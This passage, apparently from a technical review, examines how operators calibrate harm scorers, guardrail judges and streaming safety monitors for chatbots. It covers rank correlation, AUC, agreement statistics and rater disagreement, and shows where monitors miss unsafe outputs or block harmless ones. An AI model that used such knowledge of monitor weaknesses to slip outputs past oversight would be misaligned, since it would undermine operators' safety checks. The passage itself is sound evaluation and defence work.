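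The evidence on cost comes from three scorers that each began as a copy of Detoxify, the model that supplied the "human" ratings, so they probably share many of its errors. If Detoxify gives a veiled insult a low score, a retrained copy may do the same, and this would count as agreement in the experiment. Real raters would object to some of those insults. They would also disagree with one another, and ratings from a single model don't include that disagreement. The cost with human ratings could therefore be quite different.

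Chen and colleagues also measured only one of the three costs. They don't report how many prompts the calibrated system refused or how many harmless responses it withheld. Their cost formula also assumes unlimited sampling, which the guarantee doesn't cover. With the fixed candidate set, the system would generate fewer responses than the curves suggest but would refuse some prompts.

### Fixing one error rate and paying in the other

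A filter can let a harmful item through or block a harmless one. Once an operator sets the rate of one error, the rate of the other depends on the scorer.

In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) set a limit on the rate of missed attacks and try to let through as many harmless requests as possible. Their guardrail is a general-purpose language model that reads a request and returns only "block" or "allow", so the operator has no score threshold to adjust and can change only the instructions. Their simpler method generates a pool of candidate instructions and computes an upper confidence bound on each one's missed-attack rate. Among the candidates whose bound is within the limit, it picks the one that lets through the most harmless requests.

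The operator needs more labelled attacks to search a larger pool of instructions, because the method divides the failure probability among the candidates. If the target and the failure probability are both 5%, the minimum rises from 59 for a single set of instructions to 117 for a pool of 20, even if the guardrail misses none of the attacks. On four datasets of attacks such as prompt injection, the selected instructions met the target, and more harmless requests passed when the target was looser. A second method, which rewrites the instructions in response to the risk estimates, was most useful when nothing in the pool both met the target and let through enough harmless requests.

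Schirmer and colleagues use a monitor that checks an answer as the model writes it and raises an alarm the first time a safety signal drops below a calibrated threshold. They mostly cap the false-alarm rate, the share of safe outputs that trigger an alarm, rather than the share of unsafe outputs missed. They measure power, the share of unsafe outputs that the monitor catches. Under this cap, a weaker signal means the monitor misses more unsafe outputs.

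The false-alarm rate of these threshold monitors stayed controlled with every signal. (The only monitor to exceed its cap was one version of a more elaborate method, at caps of 0.05 and 0.10 on one model's answers.) Power varied widely:

| Outputs monitored | Signal | Power |
|---|---|---|
| FineHarm, single exchanges with harmful content | Small model fine-tuned on this dataset | Close to 1 |
| Anthropic Red Teaming, longer conversations | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier | Below 0.8 |
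| Mistral 7B's solutions to mathematics problems | Verifier trained to judge solution steps | Above 0.9 at a cap near 0.3 |
| The same solutions | Mistral's own token probabilities | About 0.5 at a cap near 0.3 |

Schirmer and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that a monitor needs a signal suited to its task. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in length, content and labels, and the conversations may be harder to judge. The mathematics results are a fairer comparison, because both signals were applied to the same solutions.

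Mistral solved 26% of the problems, so 1,000 solutions would include 260 correct and 740 wrong ones. If the monitor flags 30% of the correct solutions, 182 correct ones remain unflagged, whether it uses the trained verifier or token probabilities. With the verifier, fewer than 74 wrong solutions also remain, so at most 29% of the unflagged solutions are wrong. With token probabilities, about 370 wrong solutions remain, making up 67% of the unflagged ones.

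The better signal takes more compute. Token probabilities add almost none, because the model computes them anyway, while a separate verifier has to run at every step. A chatbot that resamples also has to score every response it draws, 11.8 per prompt in the earlier example. A scorer that uses more compute per response can still reduce the total if it lets more harmless responses through, because the chatbot then generates and scores fewer responses.

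Schirmer and colleagues also ran the mathematics test in reverse, capping missed detections. The monitor kept to the cap, but strict caps led to many false alarms, more for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, than for Mistral. They connect this with Claude's larger share of correct solutions. But the false-alarm rate is a proportion of the correct solutions, so having more of them doesn't raise it by itself. Two other explanations seem more likely. A strong model's rare mistakes may look more like correct work and so be harder for the verifier to detect. There are also fewer mistakes to calibrate on, which widens the margin for sampling error and requires a stricter threshold.

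## Judging the scorer by rank correlation

Before running a full calibration, an operator choosing between harm scorers wants to know which one will cause fewer needless refusals. A common shortcut is to have people rate a sample of responses and check how closely the machine scores follow their ratings. Chen and colleagues report a Spearman correlation (ρ) with human ratings for each of their three retrained scorers.

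### Computing ρ

To compute ρ, the operator ranks the responses by machine score, ranks them again by human rating, and takes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the two sets of ranks. Responses with equal values share the average of the ranks they occupy. In this example, people rated two of the five responses 0:

| Response | Machine score | Machine rank | Human rating | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
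| A | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.20 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.35 | 3 | 0.2 | 3 |
| D | 0.60 | 4 | 1.0 | 5 |
| E | 0.90 | 5 | 0.4 | 4 |

Both sets of ranks have a mean of 3. The products of the deviations from that mean add up to 3 + 1.5 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 8.5. The squared deviations add up to 10 for the machine ranks and 9.5 for the human ranks, so ρ = 8.5/√(10 × 9.5) = 0.872.

Textbooks often give a shortcut, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a response's two ranks. It is exact only when there are no ties. Here it gives 0.875, which is close enough, but harm ratings usually have far more ties than this example.

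Suppose people label 2% of responses harmful and the other 98% harmless. The harmless responses then all share one rank. If no two machine scores are equal, a scorer that ranks every harmful response above every harmless one gets the highest possible ρ, which is √(3 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 0.24. When half of the responses are harmful, the highest possible ρ is 0.87. A ρ of 0.24 can therefore indicate a perfect scorer on ordinary traffic, where few responses are harmful, but a poor one on a balanced test set.

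### Why ranks suit a threshold

A filter uses the machine score only to decide which responses fall below the threshold. If the operator squares every score, a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.09 and the same responses pass. The same is true of any strictly increasing rescaling, if the operator also rescales the grid of thresholds. Two scorers that put all responses in the same order therefore allow the same filters, and they have the same Spearman correlation with the human ratings.

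Pearson correlation on the raw scores can change when the scores are rescaled, even if their order stays the same. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested language models as judges of answer quality and rescaled their scores with an increasing function fitted to the reference ratings. The Pearson correlation rose by about 23% on average, but the judges became no better at picking the best of several answers.

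However, the argument for ranks applies only to the machine score. Rescaling the human ratings changes the risk, because the guarantee limits the ratings themselves. The difference between ratings of 0.01 and 0.02 hardly matters to an operator, but the difference between 0.02 and 1.0 may matter a lot. If these three ratings are adjacent in the ranking, ρ counts each difference as one step.

### Two scorers that ρ puts in the wrong order

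For a large set of responses without ties, let U be a response's machine rank and V its human rank, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. Each is then uniform, with a variance of 1/12. Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, give the population value as ρ = 12·cov(U, V). Since E[(U − V)²] = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2·cov(U, V), it follows that

ρ = 1 − 6·E[(U − V)²]

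Suppose the worst-rated 2% of responses (those with V above 0.98) are harmful, and raters also make fine distinctions among the harmless ones.

An *alarm scorer* ranks all harmful responses above the harmless ones and in the right order, but ranks the harmless ones at random. For harmless responses, which make up 98% of the total, the ranks U and V are independent and uniform between 0 and 0.98, so their mean squared difference is 0.98²/6. For harmful responses, U and V are equal, so the difference is zero. Over all responses, E[(U − V)²] = 0.98 × 0.98²/6 ≈ 0.157, which gives ρ = 1 − 6E[(U − V)²] ≈ 0.06.

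Suppose 2% of responses are harmful. A *manners scorer* orders the harmless responses perfectly, from courteous to rude, but gives the harmful ones the lowest scores. Each harmless response then moves up by 0.02 in normalized rank, and each harmful one moves down by 0.98. This gives E[(U − V)²] = 0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02 × 0.98² = 0.0196, so ρ is about 0.88.

Suppose the operator has one response per prompt, counts each harmful response as 1 and every other as 0, and wants a risk over all prompts of at most 1%. Ignoring sampling error, the chatbot can show 99% of responses with the alarm scorer, including every harmless one. With the manners scorer, it can show only the lowest-scoring 1%, all of which are harmful. Even with a random scorer, which has a ρ of 0, it could show half of all responses.

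This happens because ρ weights every response about equally. Moving the worst 2% of responses from the top of the order to the bottom lowers ρ from 1 to 0.88, while shuffling the other 98% lowers it from 1 to 0.06.

Real scorers can make a milder version of the manners scorer's mistake. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) compared a language-model judge with two human raters on 100 responses to harmful instructions. The Spearman correlations were 0.82 or higher, but the raters consistently gave lower safety scores than the judge. Calibrating a threshold would correct for this difference if it were uniform. But the paper attributes part of it to harmful content in neutral language, which the judge sometimes rated too safe. If the error is confined to such content, it changes the order of the responses, and no threshold can correct that.

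With yes-or-no ratings, ρ would rank the two constructed scorers correctly, with 0.24 for the alarm scorer and −0.24 for the manners scorer. The problem arises when the ratings make fine distinctions among harmless responses. This happens in the toxicity experiment of Chen and colleagues, where the "human" ratings were Detoxify's continuous scores and most responses scored low. Their ρ therefore mostly measures how similarly two classifiers order mild text.

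### What the falling cost supports

In that experiment, less sampling was needed as ρ rose, but the three scorers were built the same way and differed only in how much data they were retrained on. More data probably brought a scorer's ratings closer to those of the original Detoxify for mild and severe responses alike, so almost any measure of similarity would have shown the same pattern.

Operators usually compare scorers with different origins, such as a small toxicity classifier and a large language model following a written policy. One might be better at ranking mild remarks and the other at spotting dangerous instructions, and the experiment provides no evidence that the scorer with the higher ρ would then have the lower cost. The experiment also has only three points. Even if ρ and cost were unrelated, a higher ρ would go with a lower cost across all three points one time in six.

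### Differences between prompts and within them

Chen and colleagues compute ρ over all candidate responses, pooled across prompts. A scorer can get a high correlation this way just by recognising which prompts tend to produce harmful responses.

Suppose a tenth of prompts are provocations, half of the responses to them are harmful, and all other responses are harmless. A scorer that ranks responses to provocations above all other responses, but orders them randomly among themselves, will rank a randomly chosen harmful response above a randomly chosen harmless one 97% of the time. Yet it can't distinguish harmful from harmless responses to the same provocation. To block all harm, the operator would have to refuse every provocation, even though half of the responses would have been fine. If the scorer could also separate harmful from harmless responses to each prompt, the chatbot could resample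 and nearly always find a harmless one.

Landesberg found a large gap of this kind for answer quality, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four candidate answers each. The Pearson correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference ratings was 0.47 when pooled across prompts, but 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the highest-scored answer to each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

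A standard decomposition, which Tu and colleagues review and extend approximately to Spearman correlation, shows how little the pooled figure depends on the ordering within prompts:

r_pooled = r_between·√(I_m·I_h) + r_within·√((1 − I_m)(1 − I_h))

Here I_m and I_h are the shares of the variance in machine scores and human ratings that lie between prompts. In Landesberg's data these shares are 74% and 81%, so the ordering within prompts contributes about 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or 0.06, to the pooled correlation of 0.47.

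Easy comparisons can hide the problem further. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the test, the pooled correlation rose to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the original answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested judges on sets of six answers from six different models and on sets from a single model. Judges were about three times as inconsistent on the single-model sets, which are closer to what a chatbot produces when it is resampled. The study measured whether judges contradicted themselves, for example by changing their preference when two answers swapped places, not whether they agreed with people.

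*Time to REFLECT* (2026) also reports that judges of research agents did worse when they had to pick the correct run from a set than when they compared it with one alternative. Part of that drop comes from having more options, because a random guess is right half the time with two options and at most a fifth of the time with five or more.

A threshold filter needs both kinds of ordering. Landesberg is concerned with choosing among answers to one prompt, where differences between prompts are irrelevant. A filter uses the same threshold for every prompt, so a scorer that orders each prompt's candidates perfectly but scores all medical answers too high will still cause needless refusals. If the chatbot writes only one response per prompt, only the pooled order matters.

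Tied machine scores also limit a filter. GPT-5 gave only about 20 different scores in Landesberg's test, and two-thirds of the comparisons between similar answers were ties. A filter has to pass or block all responses with the same score, so moving from one possible threshold to the next may raise the risk from well below the target to above it.

### How precise an estimate of ρ is

The Fisher transformation gives an approximate 95% interval for ρ from n independent responses. The operator computes artanh(ρ̂), adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(1.06/(n − 3)), and converts both ends back with tanh. With 200 responses and an estimate of 0.57, the interval runs from 0.47 to 0.66. If a second scorer had an estimate of 0.68 on another 200 responses, its interval would run from about 0.60 to 0.75, and the operator couldn't be confident that it had the higher ρ. Testing both scorers on the same responses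 usually gives a more precise comparison.

*Chain of Risk* (2026) validated its severity judges on 80 examples and found a Pearson correlation of 0.82 between judges and people for final responses, compared with 0.78 between one person and another. The paper concludes that the judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. But the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.82 from 80 independent examples is 0.73 to 0.88, which includes 0.78, so the sample is small for determining which correlation is higher.

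Responses to the same prompt are not independent. With 200 prompts and 32 responses to each, the formula would use n = 6,400 and give an interval from about 0.55 to 0.59. If the responses to each prompt were nearly identical, the true uncertainty would be close to that of 200 responses. Resampling whole prompts, with all their responses, and recomputing ρ each time corrects for this. Landesberg did this 1,000 times and got an interval from 0.23 to 0.30 for the correlation within prompts. A narrow interval doesn't make ρ more informative about severe harm, though, even if the operator has enough data to estimate the manners scorer's 0.88 to three decimal places.

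### Correlation and agreement

Studies that validate automated judges often report agreement alongside or instead of correlation. Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same label. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects raw agreement for chance: κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both gave labels at random with their usual frequencies.

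Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, argue that correlation alone is not enough. They describe a hypothetical judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a κ of only 0.45. The shift would matter a lot to someone who used the scores as grades, but much less to an operator who calibrates a threshold, because it leaves the order of the responses unchanged. A scorer could therefore fail an agreement test and still make a very good filter.

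The distinction made little difference in their own data. They compared how 54 language models and three human annotators marked 1,994 answers for accuracy against a reference. Of these models, 36 had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80, and 27 of the 36 also passed a test based on κ. Those 27 are exactly the models with a correlation above 0.825, so a slightly stricter correlation test would have selected the same models.

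*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies and compares correlations with expert ratings for 13 of them. The correlations range from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. These values give a useful idea of what to expect from a judge of free text, but the median is not a typical ρ for a harm scorer, because ten of the 13 values are Pearson correlations and the tasks range from clinical summaries to counselling. The correlations varied widely even for safety ratings. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.94 on one part of a psychosocial safety rubric, while GPT-4o reached 0.48 on counselling responses rated on five safety dimensions.

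The review also cites a study in which raw agreement was 0.80 but κ was 0.59 on the same data, because one category dominated. The gap can be much larger when harm is rare. If 2% of responses are harmful, a judge that calls everything safe has a raw agreement of 98% and a κ of 0.

Recent safety papers nevertheless rely on raw agreement. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with images, checked its judge, Claude Opus 5.5, on 300 conversations and found that 89.7% of its safety decisions matched those of human raters. An operator would need to know how many of the other 31 decisions were missed harm and how many were false alarms.

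*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares GPT-4o-mini's safety judgments with human labels on 200 responses, 100 sampled from those the model called safe and 100 from those it called unsafe. The judgments matched the human labels 93% of the time, but 13 of the 14 errors were harmful responses that the model had called safe. So 13% of the responses it passed were harmful, as were 99% of those it flagged.

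In that balanced sample, the judge caught 99 of the 112 harmful responses, or 88%. Suppose it flags only 5% of a chatbot's responses, and that, as in the sample, about 13% of the responses it passes and nearly all of those it flags are harmful. Of 1,000 responses, it would flag 50 and pass 950, including about 124 harmful ones. It would then miss 71% of the harmful responses, while its raw agreement would still be 88%. The 13% might well be lower on milder traffic, but the calculation shows that an operator can't assume the detection rate from a balanced sample will hold for the chatbot's actual traffic.

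An average can also hide differences between kinds of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared judges with one another and found much higher agreement on violence and extremism than elsewhere. On whether responses contained suitable warnings, the model Command-A had a κ of 0.41 with the other judges in that category, but only 0.07 in another, where 59% of its labels still matched theirs. Low agreement between judges doesn't show which of them is wrong, but it does suggest where human ratings are most needed. (Any measure of this kind also depends on who the human raters are.)

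### Measures closer to the decision

*ROC-AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. The operator first has to decide which human rating makes a response harmful. ROC-AUC is 1 for the alarm scorer and 0 for the manners scorer, so it puts them in the right order. With yes-or-no ratings and no tied machine scores, it contains the same information as ρ:

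ρ = √(3p(1 − p)) × (2·AUC − 1)

where p is the harmful share of responses. The advantage of ROC-AUC is that it doesn't change when harmful responses merely become more common. Chen and colleagues report it for the original Detoxify (0.97) and for the retrained scorer with a ρ of 0.57 (0.86), but not for the other two.

ROC-AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many the operator would never use. The table adds two scorers with the same ROC-AUC. One ranks nine tenths of the harmful responses above every harmless response and the rest below every harmless response. The other spreads all the harmful responses evenly through the highest-scoring fifth of the harmless ones.

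| Scorer | ROC-AUC | Harmless responses withheld to catch 85% of harm | Harmless responses withheld to catch 95% of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm scorer | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Nine tenths on top, one tenth at the bottom | 0.90 | 0% | 100% |
| Spread through the top fifth | 0.90 | 17% | 19% |
| Manners scorer | 0 | 100% | 100% |

If 2% of responses are harmful and each prompt gets one response, catching 85% of the harmful responses leaves a risk of 0.3% over all prompts, and catching 95% leaves 0.1%. Which of the two scorers in the middle rows is better therefore depends on the operator's target.

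*Partial AUC* restricts the average to a range of detection rates that the operator might use. Between 90% and 100% detection, the scorer that spreads harmful responses through the top fifth passes an average of 81% of harmless responses, while the scorer that puts a tenth of the harmful responses at the bottom passes none. The operator should choose the range based on the target before looking at the results, because a different range can change which scorer ranks higher.

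Recall on the worst-rated responses is the share of the responses people rated worst that the filter blocks. It is easier to explain to a non-statistician than rank correlation, and it is the figure most relevant to an operator who limits tail risk. However, the estimate is imprecise because it rests on few cases. If the sample contains 20 such responses and the filter blocks them all, the operator can be 95% confident only that the true recall is at least 86%. People also have to rate some of the high-scoring responses, since otherwise nobody knows how much harm the filter blocked.

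Recall must be reported with the share of harmless responses withheld. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested safety judges on 35,508 responses to Chinese questions. Models helped produce the reference labels, and three experts audited samples of them. YuFeng-XGuard had the highest recall, at 63.5%. WildGuard wrongly flagged only 3.1% of safe responses but had low recall, while PolyGuard wrongly flagged 68.9%. These figures describe one decision rule for each judge. If a judge provides a score, an operator can choose another threshold, so the comparison should cover the whole range of thresholds.

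The operator can compare scorers most directly by plotting the upper confidence bound on the risk against the share of prompts refused at each threshold, then finding the share refused at the target risk. Unlike ρ, this curve accounts for the chosen risk measure, the size of the harms, the number of candidates per prompt and the margin for sampling error. It requires no ratings beyond those used for calibration. A chatbot that resamples needs a second curve for the average number of responses generated.

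An operator who uses the calibration set to pick the best of several scorers has to either divide δ among them or calibrate the chosen scorer on fresh ratings.

### What to report beside ρ

A report that gives ρ should state whether it is pooled or within prompts, how many ratings are tied, and whether the sample has the same share of harmful responses as real traffic. It should also show how the filter performs at the threshold in use. For an invented scorer, the entry might read: "ρ = 0.57 pooled (95% interval 0.47 to 0.66, resampled by prompt) and 0.31 within prompts; 60% of ratings are zero; at the calibrated threshold, the filter blocks 46 of the 50 worst-rated responses and 12% of the harmless ones, and the chatbot refuses 4% of prompts." Beside this entry, the report should plot certified risk against refusals and give separate recall figures for any category of harm that especially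 worries the operator.

If there is room to report only one number, the refusal rate at the target risk is more useful than ρ to an operator, who has a particular chatbot and target in mind. Relying on ρ alone could lead the operator to choose the manners scorer. The refusal rate can't replace ρ in a general comparison of scorers, because it is specific to one chatbot and one target.

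## Whose ratings, and how many

The guarantee limits harm as a particular group of people rated it. Chen and colleagues treat the human rating as the ground truth, but also as random, because people are uncertain in their judgements. In their example, a set of 2 million online comments, up to ten people rated each comment, and r(y) is the average of those ratings. If a company calibrates on such averages, the guarantee applies to the averages that other people from the same pool would give. If the company hired American crowdworkers as raters but serves German teenagers, the guarantee doesn't cover how the teenagers would rate harm.

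The raters are a sample too. Suppose the same four people rate the responses to all 1,000 prompts. Some people are stricter than others, and each person's average rating varies across the wider pool with a standard deviation of 0.10. The four-person average then has a standard error of 0.10/√4 = 0.05 as an estimate of the pool's average, and adding prompts won't reduce it. The guarantee holds only for those four people unless the company draws raters at random, preferably using different ones for different prompts. Differences between raters can be large. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of language models for harms to disabled people, the four raters' median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4.

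### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement is random noise, such as a slip or a hurried reading. Noise makes the filter stricter than it needs to be, so it refuses more often. Suppose all 32 candidates for every prompt are harmless, but each rater wrongly flags 2% of responses. With one rater per response, at least one candidate gets a flag for 48% of prompts, and the company records a risk of 0.48 when the true risk is zero. With three raters and a majority vote, the figure is 4%. Errors that average to zero can raise the mean or CVaR of the worst rating but never lower it, so the guarantee still covers the pool's average opinion.

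Other disagreement remains no matter how many people rate each response. If one group is only stricter than another, both put the responses in the same order, and the company can satisfy both by using the stricter group's ratings. If the groups order the responses differently, no single score can match both orders. The raters in *DisaBench* ranked categories of harm almost identically (ρ = 0.99) despite their different medians, but their average κ on whether a particular response was harmful was only 0.31.

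Raters may also answer a different question from the one the company asked. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple set of rules to each rater's safety labels and compared it with rules fitted to expert labels. Some raters had labelled a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's reply. If many raters make this mistake, averaging their ratings won't remove it. The ratings then depend on the prompt, so the filter refuses difficult topics and resampling can't help.

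The same comparison also revealed gaps in the policy. Some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of contradicting a harmful remark, or asked a friendly follow-up question. The experts called such replies safe, but the instructions didn't make clear whether they were. Better training could correct raters who misread the task, but for these replies the company would first have to decide what it considers safe.

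### One judge, two panels

Raters on a panel can agree closely and still measure the wrong thing. Narayanan (2026) demonstrates this in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, using 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote from 100 news articles. A panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan also had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model score the summaries, and compared its scores with each panel's average.

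| Measure, range over the four qualities | Experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the judge with the panel | 0.43–0.61 | 0.03–0.07 |
| Correlation of one member with the rest of the panel | 0.60–0.93 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Variance explained by which system wrote the summary | 18–34% | about 1% |

Each crowdworker's ratings predicted the others' well, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. For coherence, the estimated reliability of the panel average was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, so both panels would have passed a standard reliability check. A weak judge doesn't explain the gap either. The experts' average had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.07 with the crowd ratings, and so predicted them no better than the judge did. When Narayanan moved from the smallest version of the judge to one 64 times as large, the judge's average correlation with the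 experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowd stayed at 0.05 or below.

The article being summarized explained 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowd ratings, compared with about 6% expected by chance, while the system that wrote the summary explained no more than chance. Neither summary length nor a tendency to rate all four qualities by one overall impression accounted for the gap between the panels, and its cause remains unknown. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second. This probably made them look more reliable, because their agreement (Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance) rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowdworkers' agreement was 0.49, higher than the experts' in the first round. Narayanan doesn't claim that either panel is right.

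This study was about summaries rather than harm, but the same situation would be serious for a safety filter. Suppose two panels each rate 10% of responses harmful, independently, and the company calibrates its filter on one panel's ratings, with a target of harmful responses to at most 5% of all prompts. If the scorer matches that panel perfectly, the filter refuses 5% of prompts and meets the target exactly, but harm as rated by the other panel falls only from 10% to 9.5%.

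### Who finds a chatbot unsafe

The most thorough evidence on safety ratings comes from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), in which 123 Americans rated the same 350 conversations. In these conversations, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. In-house safety experts also labelled each conversation.

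The experts disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. They labelled 30% unsafe that the crowd labelled safe, and 4% safe that the crowd labelled unsafe. On these conversations, a company that used the crowd's majority label would record a harm rate 26 percentage points lower than one that used the experts' labels. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary traffic, because the conversations were adversarial and the sample deliberately included many with unsafe labels. It also isn't obvious which labels the company should prefer. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, which compares the crowd and expert labels for 350 such conversations, argues against treating the expert labels as the truth.

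The crowd's average rating was stable, however. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, split 112 of the raters into random halves, and the halves' averages had a correlation of 0.95. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of about 0.6 with the overall average, so noise in the crowd's ratings can't explain most of the disagreement. Most raters called 27 conversations unsafe that GPT-4 had called safe, usually because the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a medical, legal or personal question. GPT-4 was stricter than the raters about stereotypes and about neutral replies to hateful remarks.

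Differences between demographic groups are harder to establish. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) estimates that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe. Among White and South Asian raters, women reported more risks than men, but among East Asian raters they reported fewer, so a panel balanced only by gender could still report too many or too few risks. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) reports ratings of gender-related responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, but this figure comes from an ordinal regression, so it probably describes the odds of a higher rating, not an 18% lower score. Raters also differed widely within each group, with a Krippendorff's α for toxicity of only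 0.33 to 0.44.

A model can match the crowd as a whole and still match some groups poorly. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) replace one human rating in each small panel with a model's rating and check whether disagreement rises by no more than about 10%. On the 350 conversations, four models passed when the panels came from the whole crowd. Only one, Gemma-3-12B, also passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

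This may not mean that the three models predict Latinx raters' judgments worst. Aroyo and colleagues found that these raters agreed with one another more than other groups did, and the test allows less extra disagreement when raters agree with one another. Movva and colleagues found no significant difference in how well GPT-4 matched ten groups defined by race and gender, but they had too few raters to rule one out. For Latinx women, any correlation between 0.44 and 0.64 would have been consistent with a random group of raters of the same size.

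### Turning ten ratings into one

If two of ten people rate a response 1 and the other eight rate it 0, the average is 0.2. The average would also be 0.2 if all ten found the response mildly rude and rated it 0.2. What the guarantee covers therefore depends on how the company combines ratings. The table assumes a target of 0.05 for mean risk over all prompts, no sampling error, and ratings of 0 from everyone for all other responses. It also assumes that the two people who object are the only members of their group on the panel.

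| Rating used | Value for this response | Largest share of prompts that may get such a response |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.2 | 25% |
| Majority vote | 0 | 100% |
| Maximum | 1 | 5% |
| Average in each group, with a limit for each | 0 and 1 | 5% |

If the company averages across raters, it can meet its target while the smaller group's risk is 0.25. In general, if a group makes up a share w of the raters, a limit of α on the average lets that group's risk reach α/w. With majority voting, the smaller group has no protection.

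The maximum rating captures an objection from any rater on the panel, but its meaning depends on the panel's size. If each rater independently flags 2% of harmless responses by mistake, the maximum over ten raters flags 18% of them, and the maximum over a hundred flags 87%. Ten raters may also miss a minority view. If 5% of people would object to a response, a random panel of ten has a 60% chance of including none of them.

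Averaging also hides part of the tail. Suppose half of all prompts get a response that two raters in ten rate 1, and all other ratings are 0. The CVaR of the averages over the worst tenth is 0.2. But if one randomly chosen person rates each response, a tenth of the ratings are 1, and the CVaR is 1.0. A company should therefore calibrate on single ratings if it wants to limit the worst experiences of individual users, and on averages if it wants to limit responses that most people find bad.

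Aggregation also matters when ratings are used for training. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned models on toxicity ratings and reduced toxicity about 53% more when they kept every rating than when they used the majority vote. For safety labels, Oesterling and colleagues propose adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority, so that an objection from any group flags a response. That amounts to taking the maximum over groups, so one group's misreading of the task could block harmless responses.

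### Separate limits for groups

A company can require the risk to stay below α in every group of raters. It computes one upper confidence bound per group at each threshold and stops the scan as soon as any bound exceeds α. As with several kinds of risk, it doesn't have to divide δ among the groups. With three raters from each of five ethnic groups, every response needs 15 ratings instead of three, although the same people can also represent groups by age or gender. Refusals also increase because the strictest group determines the threshold.

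Separate thresholds for groups of users require more calibration data, because each group has its own prompts and needs its own calibration set. With the target and δ both at 5%, each group needs at least 59 prompts, so ten groups need 590. The usual way to get 95% confidence that all ten limits hold at once is to divide δ by ten, which raises the minimum to 104 prompts per group, or 1,040 in total.

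*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) measured how many answers a similar scheme loses. The study used multiple-choice science questions instead of harm ratings, grouped them by difficulty, and limited the error rate among answered questions to 10%. With one threshold for all questions, the model Qwen3-4B answered 85% of them. With group limits it answered 48%, and 1.8% of its answers were wrong, far below the 10% limit. Most of this loss came from the way the method passes questions from narrow groups to broader ones, not from dividing δ.

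Their method needs two corrections. They accept groups with as few as 30 calibration questions, but after dividing δ among five groups, even a group with no errors needs 44 correct answers to pass. They also take the highest threshold that passes anywhere on a grid of 100, as *LEC* did, and their proof doesn't account for that choice. Fixed-sequence testing would repair the proof. The flaw may help explain why their single-threshold baseline exceeded its target in 11% of trials with Qwen3-4B, instead of at most 5%. They attribute this to the small calibration set, but the exact binomial bound they use is valid at any sample size. Measuring each result on only about 586 test questions also adds error.

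### More raters or more prompts

With a fixed budget, the company has to choose between more raters per response and more prompts. To estimate what extra raters would add, it can use figures from Movva and colleagues, who found that a typical rater had a correlation of 0.51 with the crowd's average, while the average of three raters had a correlation of 0.72. Both figures, and the 0.95 correlation between halves, fit a simple model in which about a quarter of the variance in single ratings reflects shared opinion and the rest is specific to the rater. In this model, the average of ten raters would have a correlation of about 0.88 with the crowd's average.

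Suppose the company can pay for 3,000 ratings, generates one response per prompt, and wants to estimate the mean risk. If it collects one rating for each of 3,000 responses, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/3,000. If it collects ratings from ten people for each of 300 responses, the variance is proportional to (0.25 + 0.75/10)/300, and the standard error is 1.8 times as large. For the same number of ratings, using more prompts therefore gives a more precise estimate of the mean, provided that the company draws its raters at random from a large pool.

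It is worth paying for several raters per response when the company counts the worst of 32 candidates, because noise in the ratings then inflates the risk. Only multiple ratings of the same response can show whether people disagree about it. A tail bound can require tens of thousands of prompts with the loosest method, which is a reason to look for cheaper information.

### Using machine scores without trusting them

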